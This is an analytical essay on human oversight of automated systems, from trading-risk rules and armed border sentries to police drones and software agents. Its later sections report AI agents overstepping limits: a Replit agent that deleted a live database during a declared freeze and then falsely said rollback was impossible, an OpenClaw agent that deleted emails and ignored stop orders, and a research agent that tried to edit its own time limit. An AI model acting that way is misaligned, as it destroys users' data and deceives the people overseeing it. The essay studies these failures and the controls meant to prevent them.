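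CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said the market recovered because the pause let traders supply the orders it lacked. The timing fits this explanation, but CME had an interest in it, and one episode cannot show what would have happened without the pause. The pause covered only one market, and some individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level.

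This is a third arrangement, besides the human gate and the human switch, in which one machine stops others so that people can catch up. People set the price range and the length of the pause beforehand, so nobody has to notice the problem when it occurs. Five seconds is a long time for trading software but hardly enough for a person to read a screen and decide, so this pause probably helped automated traders more than their supervisors.

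Later rules for individual US stocks allow more time. Under the "limit up-limit down" (LULD) system, a 15-second warning state begins when the best bid or offer reaches the edge of a price band, according to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). If that quote is still there after 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Staff at different firms can use that time to check their systems and call each other.

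A price-triggered pause would not have been enough to protect Knight. The SEC linked Knight's orders to price moves above 10 per cent in only 37 of the 154 stocks. The exchange could not tell from prices alone that a broker had already filled its customers' orders. The router could also have resumed sending orders when a pause ended. Only Knight had the information needed to recognise the error and stop it at its source.

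### Whose limits count

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or give customers this access. These brokers must have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates.

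The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A customer's program may decide what to buy and send the order through the broker's connection, but the customer must not be able to raise the broker's limits. The rule thus separates the decision to trade from the authority to block the trade. The broker may assign certain legal compliance checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but remains responsible for the whole system. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

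Knight had exclusive control over its router, so no one else prevented it from enforcing a limit. It broke the rule because its firm-wide controls could not stop orders from leaving. In March 2012 its chief executive had signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. The SEC called the omission an unintentional drafting error. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

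Knight paid $12 million, less than 3 per cent of its trading loss, to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC brought the case against the company alone. Its order mentions the technician who missed the eighth server but does not name or charge them. In Tempe, by contrast, only the employee in the car faced criminal charges. The SEC was enforcing a rule about the firm's controls, so it did not have to decide which employee was most to blame.

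Brokers still sometimes leave their risk controls to others. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that let an exchange set their financial thresholds or did not understand how a vendor's controls worked.

European rules are more specific about how to stop. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. A firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Its compliance staff must always have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who can use it. The firm must also have a policy for using it, and Knight lacked guidance of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated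 Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a similar function that they can use against erroneous duplicate orders.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed Knight's 4 million trades. A more relevant requirement of RTS 6 is that firms limit how many times a strategy can repeat. After a set number of repetitions, the system must shut itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. A person can stop the system before this shutdown and decides whether it restarts afterwards, whereas the Chicago pause ended automatically.

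RTS 6 also requires monitoring systems to alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight's average rate, the router would have made about 7,400 trades in that time and added $12 million to its positions. The automatic limits therefore have to act first, so that losses don't grow while staff decide what to do next.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market supervisors in the EU, addressed Knight's kind of error in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). ESMA tells firms to compare the running total of child orders with the original parent order, so that an algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. It also distinguishes a hard block, which a trader cannot override, from a soft block, a warning the trader can dismiss. The distinction matches Inagaki and Sheridan's hard and soft protection in cars.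 The briefing is not binding, although RTS 6 itself is.

### Trading agents built on language models

A language model can read news and company reports, form a view of a share and place an order through a broker's software. There is little public evidence about how such agents behave with real money. Simulated trading is a poor substitute because simulated orders do not move prices and nobody has to stop a failing agent before it loses real money. The available evidence is not enough to reliably estimate how often these agents make serious errors or how quickly their users notice.

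Responsibility is clearer, at least for professional firms in the EU. ESMA's briefing applies the existing rules to any software that determines part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, and has no separate rules for language models. The table below applies its guidance to possible uses of a language model.

| What the language model does | Is it algorithmic trading? | Who must ensure compliance |
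|---|---|---|
| Points out an opportunity; a trader sets and places the order | No | The trader's firm, under its general duty to prevent erroneous orders |
| Sets the price or quantity; a trader approves each order | Yes | The trader's firm |
| Decides and sends orders by itself | Yes | The firm using it |
| Does either of the last two, but an outside company supplies it | Yes | The firm using it, fully and solely |
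| Trades for a client through another firm's direct connection | Yes | The firm providing the connection, and the client too if it is an authorised investment firm |

A trader who must approve each order is a gate, but the trading still falls under the rules because ESMA looks at who or what determined the details of the order. A firm therefore cannot avoid the requirements for testing and automatic limits by having an employee click "approve". Baum and Laux also would not count an unthinking click as oversight.

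A firm that rents a language model remains responsible for a system that another company built and may later change. ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent and to retest an algorithm after any material change. Retraining a machine-learning component can be such a change, and a series of small adjustments can add up to one. The firm would therefore need to know when its supplier had updated the model. It must also be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. Investigators could trace Knight's failure to a flag and a misplaced counter, but establishing why a language model chose a particular trade is often much harder.

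ESMA notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently list AI-based trading as a high-risk use, although the list is subject to annual review. Firms that trade with AI therefore do not have to meet the Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems. ESMA has said it will keep monitoring the technology and may update its guidance.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 covers orders that pass through a broker's connection, and its text makes no exception for orders composed by an AI system. The broker's limits should therefore stop a customer's agent from repeating an order thousands of times, as Knight's router did. They might not stop an agent that misread a headline and spent $5,000 of its user's money on the wrong company's shares, because the order could have a normal price and size and be within the user's credit limit. The rule does not determine whether the user, the agent's developer or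 the broker should bear that loss.

Limits at individual brokers could also fail to prevent a problem that many agents cause together. If thousands of users relied on the same model, their agents might react to the same news by selling at the same time, each within its own limit. In the flash crash, the selling program did what its user had set it to do, and the market still fell sharply. An exchange's automatic pause could interrupt a sell-off by many agents, but there is too little evidence to say how likely such a sell-off is.

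## Surveillance robots and sentries that choose what to watch

Knight's monitoring tool sent no alerts, so the staff had to spot abnormal positions themselves. A surveillance robot does the spotting for a guard. It patrols or scans an area, classifies what its sensors detect, decides what to follow and raises an alarm. The South Korean company Samsung Techwin made such patrol vehicles for places like weapons depots. According to SecurityInformed, they can work out their own position and recognise patterns, and the larger model detects targets up to 4 kilometres away.

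A guard in the control room also runs a full decision cycle, watching the same area through cameras, deciding that a figure looks suspicious and sending a patrol. The robot and the guard can disagree, as in any mixed human-agent system, but the robot also affects the guard's decision earlier by selecting which images the guard sees. If it classifies a person as a deer, no alarm sounds and the guard has nothing to disagree with. A guard can therefore have full authority over the response and still decide only the cases the robot picks out. By contrast, the Waymo car in Austin sent its remote agent a question about the bus, so the agent knew there was something to judge.

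### The SGR-A1 on the Korean border

Samsung Techwin also built an armed sentry, the SGR-A1, for the demilitarized zone (DMZ), the 250-kilometre buffer between North and South Korea. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) lists its sensors as three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software. They can detect a person up to two miles away by day and one mile at night. The sentry can challenge an intruder aloud and recognise surrender, for instance when someone drops a weapon and raises their hands. It carries a light machine gun with a range of 800 metres.

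Accounts differ on whether the robot could fire without a human command. Velez-Green thinks it probably could, citing a university report for the US Navy, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news outlets. He also cites the leader of Samsung's design team, who said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot was able to decide. This is weak evidence, because a designer could say the same of a gun that cannot fire without a human command.

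Samsung denied that its SGR-A1 sentry could fire on its own. The company said in 2007 that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Samsung had a motive to deny it, because the sentry had attracted bad publicity as a killer robot. But Human Rights Watch (2012), which had no reason to play down the danger, also said the sentry fired only on a human's command. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the SGR-A1 could only alert an operator, who then took over, spoke to the intruder through the sentry's audio equipment and decided whether to shoot. The evidence suggests that the sentry needed human approval to fire in normal use, but does not rule out an autonomous mode that Samsung never advertised.

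Even the sentry's location is uncertain. Samsung said it had deployed the robots along the DMZ, but SIPRI found that South Korea had never fielded them inside the zone, where the 1953 armistice bans such weapons. Both accounts could be true if the sentries stood just outside the zone. SIPRI also found that the army had tried them in Afghanistan and Iraq. South Korea had retired them by 2017.

StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reports that South Korea halted plans to replace border guards with sensors and armed robots, some of them from Samsung, after a year-long test in which the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross. Requiring a human command protects people whom the robot wrongly identifies as targets, but it doesn't help when the sensors miss an intruder, because the operator never receives a request.

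How the robot labels people also matters, even when it detects them correctly. Velez-Green says its engineers programmed it to treat anyone in the DMZ as an enemy, and defends this on the grounds that civilians do not live there and most refugees leave North Korea through China. Yet the earlier trial counted refugees among the people the sensors had to find. SIPRI notes that such sentries recognise people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. An operator alerted to an "enemy" therefore has to question the label, because it is based only on where the person is.

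### One gun with three settings

With the same cameras and gun, the SGR-A1's operator is a gate if the sentry needs a command to fire, or a switch if it can fire under supervision. Velez-Green argues for the switch because one person may have to monitor several sentries, and waves of attackers could produce requests faster than anyone can answer them. A sniper could also escape while the sentry waits for permission. Seoul is only 35 miles away, so a delay at the border could have serious consequences. If a sentry malfunctioned, the operator could stop it with a remote signal or a control on the machine. But Velez-Green concedes that the operator would probably not foresee the first wrongful shooting and could only prevent further ones. The operator would not be a working switch for that first shooting, just as a driver is not one during automatic emergency braking.

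DODAAM, another South Korean company, faced this choice when it sold a heavier sentry gun, the Super aEgis II. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes the gun as able to detect and fire at people autonomously from up to 3 kilometres away. SIPRI reports that DODAAM originally designed it to carry out every step by itself, including questioning and warning the people it detected. Prospective customers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a choice of modes.

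| Mode | The operator's part | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Enters a password to unlock the gun, then gives the command to fire | The gun does not fire |
| Human on the loop | Supervises and can override | The gun can fire |
| Human out of the loop | None while the gun is operating | The gun can fire |

DODAAM said all its customers at the time used the first mode. SIPRI took this from a 2015 BBC article, and nobody appears to have checked the customers' settings independently. DODAAM's account of the customers' request is more credible than most company claims because it shows buyers doubting the product. It also goes against the common assumption that armies always want as much autonomy as possible.

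The approval step is nevertheless a setting. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a description of a system that can work with a human in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers. To tell who controls such a weapon, someone inspecting it would need to know its settings, who may change them and what orders its operators have, because the hardware alone would not show this.

Staffing can weaken a gate without any change to the settings. The SGR-A1 reportedly needed at least two people for each robot, an operator and a commander. StrategyPage (2020) reported that each Super aEgis II operator handled several guns. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, names South Korea's shrinking population as one reason for replacing human sentries with machines. The shrinking population will also limit the number of operators. If five guns request a decision at once, the operator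 can still withhold permission from all of them, but may not have time to judge each request.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that a person has selected.

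The phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. It also distinguished judgment from manual control. Judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who switches on a sentry for one night in an area that scouts have found empty might therefore exercise enough judgment, even if nobody approves individual shots. In principle, all three modes of the Super aEgis II could comply.

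The directive is more specific in requiring that operators have adequate training and an interface they can readily understand. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

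The directive doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of weapons per operator, and it doesn't define what information the operator must have. Two review panels could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same sentry. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon had again left the phrase unexplained. An annotated reading from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, points out that the phrase is central to the American position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been significant.

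There is a good practical argument for flexibility. Some tanks carry systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and these would be useless if a person had to approve every shot. SIPRI reports that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker fires from at least 400 metres away, and that some systems react in under a millisecond. But a sentry that detects someone walking 2 kilometres away usually leaves minutes for a decision, so the Pentagon could set stricter requirements for weapons aimed at people without giving up its defences against missiles. It already accepts a firmer rule for nuclear weapons. DiNapoli notes that the White House bars agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to launch them.

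The policy is also changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets, which now anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance describes current practice as a human initiating the action, so the human's role would shift from starting an action to monitoring it and stopping it if necessary. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which fits the guidance only as a description of current practice. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reported. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating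 the definitions, because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

For surveillance, the most important gap in the 2023 directive is that it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It therefore doesn't cover an unarmed drone that selects which people a targeting officer sees, even though the drone can influence an attack as much as the weapon's own software does. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and that no equivalent policy covers law enforcement or border control.

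### Police drones that launch themselves

Many American police departments now send a drone to an emergency call before an officer arrives ("drone as first responder"). Departments need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA simplified the process in April 2025, and by February 2026 more than 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies had obtained waivers, according to the digital rights group EFF. Not all of them have started flying. The FAA requires waivers to reduce the risk of collisions with other aircraft, so they do not settle what the police may film.

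Software can decide when to launch a drone. In Minnetonka, Minnesota, a rooftop drone can take off automatically when a 911 call meets the programme's criteria (Hoodline, *Minnetonka's Rooftop Drone Squad Now Solves One in Five 911 Calls*, 2026). A remote pilot then flies it, and supervisors and pilots watch the video and help decide what response to send, if any. Lancaster, California, also combines automated launch with human pilots (Payne, *Lancaster PD autonomous drone response system*, 2026). In Chula Vista, California, pilots listen to 911 calls and fly the drones from their desks (UAS Vision, *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*).

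The launch criteria determine which scenes get a drone, and a pilot who flies it at the scene largely determines where its camera points. City officials can exercise some human control by setting the criteria in advance, but nobody has to consider whether a particular call justifies filming the neighbourhood.

BriefGlance's *Skydio's Drone System Hits 10M Calls, Reshaping 911 Response*, which draws on material from the drone maker Skydio, describes drone launches triggered by a gunshot detector, often before anyone has dialled 911. In these cases, one machine's classification of a noise launches another machine. A false alarm would still put a camera over the street, although the pilot could see that nothing was happening and send the drone back.

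The drone's pictures can also replace an officer's visit. In the FAA's *Eyes in the Sky*, the founder of the drone programme in Pearland, Texas, said that drones alone settle 24 to 25 per cent of its 911 calls and reach the scene three to six minutes before officers. That can spare people an unnecessary encounter with armed police. But if the video shows nothing wrong and the department sends nobody, no officer is there to discover what the camera missed, such as a person lying injured indoors. When officers do go, the drone operator may choose which details from the video to pass on. In Los Angeles, the operator relays information to officers on their way to the scene, according to the LAPD's *Drone as First Responder*.

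Police can store the video, share it and analyse it later. EFF reports that the supplier Flock Safety turned its drones into flying number-plate readers in 2025, which required little extra software. The pilot's job stays the same, but the system now picks out every passing car. EFF also warns that automation lets one person fly several drones at once, which leaves them less attention for each camera.

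Oversight so far has focused on permission and disclosure. California's Assembly Bill 481 requires police to give notice before they acquire drones, adopt a policy for their use and publish annual reports. Chula Vista's council unanimously approved its police department's report in April 2026. Berkeley's Police Accountability Board asked the UC Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center to review a proposed drone policy, including its effects on civil liberties and racial equity, before the police had acquired the system. According to DroneXL, an oversight report on New York's police drones found a lack of transparency.

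The Californian annual reports cover inventory, use, purchases and public complaints, but none of these would show how often a drone's video led police to the wrong decision. Complaints are a weak substitute, because people can complain only if they know a drone filmed them. EFF says leaked footage from San Francisco showed how easily drones could watch innocent people for minutes without their noticing.

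### Judgment that begins after the selection

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University argue that systems like these can weaken human judgment while leaving human authority formally intact. In their account, an AI system begins as an analytic tool, and a person visibly makes the decision. As its role grows, the system ranks, filters and frames the information before anyone looks at it, which partly determines what the person decides. Faster operations leave less time for reflection, and a record of good performance makes people less inclined to question the system's output.

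They add that the same system may report on the consequences. Commanders then infer what happened from its data rather than observing it directly, so they can miss an error in the original selection. A police department runs a similar risk if it decides not to send an officer because of a drone's video and then judges that decision by the same video.

Annett and Giordano say that early military surveillance systems have already shown this narrowing of options before review, but they give no example or measurement. South Korea's border trial supports part of the claim by showing that sensors can miss people who matter. It did not test whether a machine's ranking changes the judgment of someone who sees all the relevant information. Annett and Giordano also say that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in every operational engagement, but the directive's wording is weaker than that.

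The remedies they propose are mandatory human checkpoints, outputs that operators can understand, and decision logs that others can audit. A checkpoint after the filter has the same limitation as the SGR-A1's approval step, because the person sees only what the filter let through. Logs would help more if they also recorded what the system rejected.

### When a filter improves attention

A guard watching 20 screens without a filter also misses things. The guard has to choose where to look, and people are poor at watching for rare events, as Mackworth's vigilance experiments showed. Samsung's spokesman said border guards "can easily fall asleep", in an interview quoted by We Are The Mighty. Velez-Green argues that even a sentry that needs permission to fire would raise the alarm faster than a soldier, because it does not tire. Annett and Giordano accept that autonomy can reduce some human errors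 and mental overload.

Suppose an intruder appears briefly on one of 20 screens. A guard looking at one screen at a time has a 5 per cent chance of watching the right one, and recognises an intruder 95 per cent of the time. Software that checks every screen flags 90 per cent of intruders. With these invented values, the chances of catching the intruder are:

guard alone: 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent

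guard with software: 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86 per cent

Even if the guard became careless and recognised only half of the flagged intruders, that would still be 45 per cent of all intruders, nine times the rate for the guard alone. With these figures, it would be hard to justify removing the filter to protect the guard's independence.

Even if the guard judged every alert perfectly, the result would rise only to 90 per cent, because the software never flags the other 10 per cent. That figure is also an average. An intruder who knows what the software ignores might get past it almost every time, perhaps by crawling under a blanket that hides body heat. A guard who watches only alerts would then do worse than one who glances at the screens at random.

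False alarms are the other limit. If animals and branches cause 10,000 movements a night and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, the guard receives 100 false alerts. Even with one real intruder every night, fewer than one alert in 100 would be genuine, so the guard would have good reason to expect the next one to be false. Less sensitive software would send fewer false alerts but miss more people.

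More information does not necessarily lead to a better decision. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and already expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending warplane, and a person decided to fire. A display that put the climb and the civilian signal in front of the officers might have helped them, but a machine would still have been selecting what to show them.

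Whether a filter helps therefore depends on how much it misses and whether anyone can find out. Alerts alone cannot reveal the misses, since a missed intruder produces no alert. An organisation can measure them by sending people across the perimeter without telling the guards when, and by reviewing a random sample of the footage the software discarded. The random sample would rarely contain an intruder, so the staged crossings would give a usable error rate much sooner. They would also keep the guards in practice.

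## Software agents acting inside a user's accounts

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by using tools, such as commands that edit files or send email. Most current agents use a language model to choose each step. A software agent acts by the same means as the person it works for, whereas a guard and a surveillance robot usually act by different means. A coding agent works on the same files and databases as the programmer, and a personal agent reads and answers mail in its owner's inbox, often with the owner's full permissions.

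A software agent acting inside a user's accounts is one of the plainest examples of two complete decision cycles on one task. If a customer emails to ask for a refund, the agent can read the message, decide that the request is reasonable and reply. The user can do the same, and either can delete the message before the other has seen it. A driver feels the steering wheel move when the car steers, but a user in a meeting gets no such sign that the agent is at work. The customer may also be unable to tell which of the two replied.

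### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz set out a rule for when a program should act without being asked. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program can take the next step. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

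The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The value of doing nothing has the same form, because failing to help can also have a cost. Suppose that a wanted action gains 10, an unwanted one costs 30 and inaction is worth 0. The agent should act only if

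10p − 30(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.75

The agent must therefore be more than 75 per cent sure. If an unwanted action caused a loss of 990, for instance by destroying records, the agent would have to be more than 99 per cent sure.

The agent's third option is to ask the user. Suppose that the user always answers correctly and that the interruption lowers the payoff by 2. The agent then gains 8 if the user wants the action and loses 2 if not, so asking has an expected value of 10p − 2, where p is the probability that the user wants the action.

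| Probability that the user wants the action | Acting | Asking | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −26 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | −10 | 3 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 97% | 8.8 | 7.7 | 0 |

The option of asking replaces the single threshold of 75 per cent with two. The agent should do nothing below 20 per cent, ask between 20 and about 93 per cent, and act above that. It therefore takes fewer actions without asking, and is useful in cases where it would otherwise have done nothing. If the penalty for each question were 7.5 or more, asking would never be the best choice.

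Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with a long message, because people took longer to read it. Users could set both thresholds themselves.

LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the user could close an unwanted calendar window. An agent that deletes files or sends money needs a much better estimate of what its user wants. The calculation also assumes that the user's answer is right, an assumption that some formal models of deference do not make. An agent following the rule asks only when it is unsure, so if it is wrongly 99 per cent sure that the user wants something deleted, it will delete it without asking.

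### The deleted database at Replit

Replit lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an app with it. Replit's agent then deleted the app's live database, which SaaStr says held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" them, according to SFist (2025). These instructions would have let him block any change before it was made, but they existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still had permission to write to the database, and nothing outside the agent enforced the freeze. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and posted that there was no way to enforce one. Seconds after the post, the agent broke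 the new freeze, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

Lemkin reportedly warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but accounts differ on what the warnings were about. SaaStr connects them with the freeze. The Register quotes them from a video in which Lemkin also complained about a database of 4,000 invented people, so they may have been about made-up data. In either case, the agent's permissions allowed it to do what Lemkin had forbidden.

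Lemkin did not know that the preview and live versions of the app shared a database. SaaStr's team had assumed that each version had its own. The agent had direct access to the shared database and ran destructive commands after some of its queries returned no results. It later wrote that it had "panicked", a word that many news reports repeated. The agent's account is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an earlier action without any reliable record of what caused it.

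The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described the function as also reversing database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he now knew to challenge statements like the agent's.

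The freeze could not stop the agent. The rollback could repair the damage, but Lemkin almost did not use it because he had relied on the agent to tell him whether it existed. Annett and Giordano warn of a similar reliance on a system's own reports in military command.

Lemkin probably had no chance to intervene during the deletion. In his first post, he wondered whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now", which suggests that he was not watching. If he learned of the deletion only afterwards, a stop button would not have helped him.

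Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the agent reads live data through a copy it cannot change. Even if the agent loses or disregards an instruction, it cannot delete live records through that copy. SaaStr objected that this does not create a true code freeze, since the agent can still change the program when told not to.

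Restricting access works only if the agent cannot change the restriction. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a research agent from Sakana AI whose operators had set a sensible time limit on its experiments, but in a file that the agent could rewrite. When experiments ran too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

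### The email agent that did not stop

Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting messages anyway, hundreds of them according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

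Yue explained the cause in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. The procedure had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Compaction shortens a conversation that has become too long for the language model to process, usually by replacing the older parts with a summary. Yue said her original instruction disappeared during compaction. She believed the agent was waiting for her approval, but it was working from a record that no longer contained that condition. A similar mismatch can occur in driving, when the driver believes the car is in control while the car's system operates as if the driver were.

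Her trust came from weeks of testing, but the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the problem never appeared. She later called this a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

According to Willison's description of Yue's screenshot, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of which included a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue then ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended the program, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

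OpenClaw did have a stop command. According to a reply to Yue quoted by PC Gamer, the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. Release notes for a test version dated 24 February, the day after her post, show that the developers added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list of stop commands, but still required the command to be sent on its own (OpenClaw, 2026). This suggests that the software had treated her orders as ordinary conversation because they did not match its list.

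With the new list, her first order would have stopped the agent at 6:01. "Stop don't do anything" would probably still have failed, because it contains more than a recognised command. Strict matching keeps a message such as "stop sending me the weekly report" from aborting an unrelated task. But an unnecessary pause does far less harm than deleting hundreds of emails, so there is a good case for stopping first and asking what the user meant.

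PC Gamer suggested that the episode might not be genuine, partly because Yue never tried the single word "stop". The release notes do not rule this out, but they show that the list lacked two phrases a worried user might well type.

Yue had full authority over the agent throughout, but she could not exercise it from her phone because her orders had to pass through software that did not recognise them. Ending the program on its host computer worked because this did not depend on the agent interpreting a message. However, she had to run to the computer before she could intervene. If she had been an hour away, the agent could have finished before she got there.

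Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, asked whether the user, the developer or a lack of regulation was responsible for such failures. Ahmed reported that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, had warned of "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm. In this case, Yue, the user, readily called the failure her own mistake. She had chosen to give an experimental agent access to her real inbox, and she knew more about the risks than most people would, but she had designed neither the compaction process that could drop a safety condition nor the stop command that required exact wording. Passi and Singh warn that users of agents can become moral crumple zones, and Yue's response illustrates how easily that can happen.

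### From approving to monitoring

The Replit and OpenClaw incidents show what can go wrong, but two cases cannot show how people usually supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, drawn from its coding agent, Claude Code, and from software that customers had built on Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only individual tool uses in the customers' software. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the interactions and did not read them.

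By default at the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action before taking it. Users could turn this off and let the agent proceed unless they interrupted it. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

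Anthropic's researchers conclude that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to monitoring the agent as it runs. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because a refusal stops the agent before it acts. A user who lets the agent run must interrupt it if it goes wrong. On this reading, the same change explains why experienced users both let the agent run more often and interrupt it more often.

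The same figures are compatible with people simply reviewing less. If a user interrupts nine turns in 100, the data do not show whether the user was watching the other 91. The reasons for the interruptions are also ambiguous. In 32 per cent of cases the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, which fits active monitoring. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, but a user can notice that an agent is slow without checking its work. In 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

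Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they dislike. The most experienced users are also unusually active. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Their habits may not generalize to an occasional user with an email agent.

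Neither reading is proved, because the study did not measure how many errors the users missed. Researchers could test the two readings by inserting known mistakes into the work of agents running with automatic approval and counting how many users intervene in time.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches 35 per cent of the time and seeking approval or confirmation before an action only 11 per cent of the time. Most of its questions therefore helped it find out what the user wanted or obtain something it needed. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Such questions cannot replace outside checks because, under Horvitz's rule, an agent that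 has lost the instruction to wait has no reason to ask about it.

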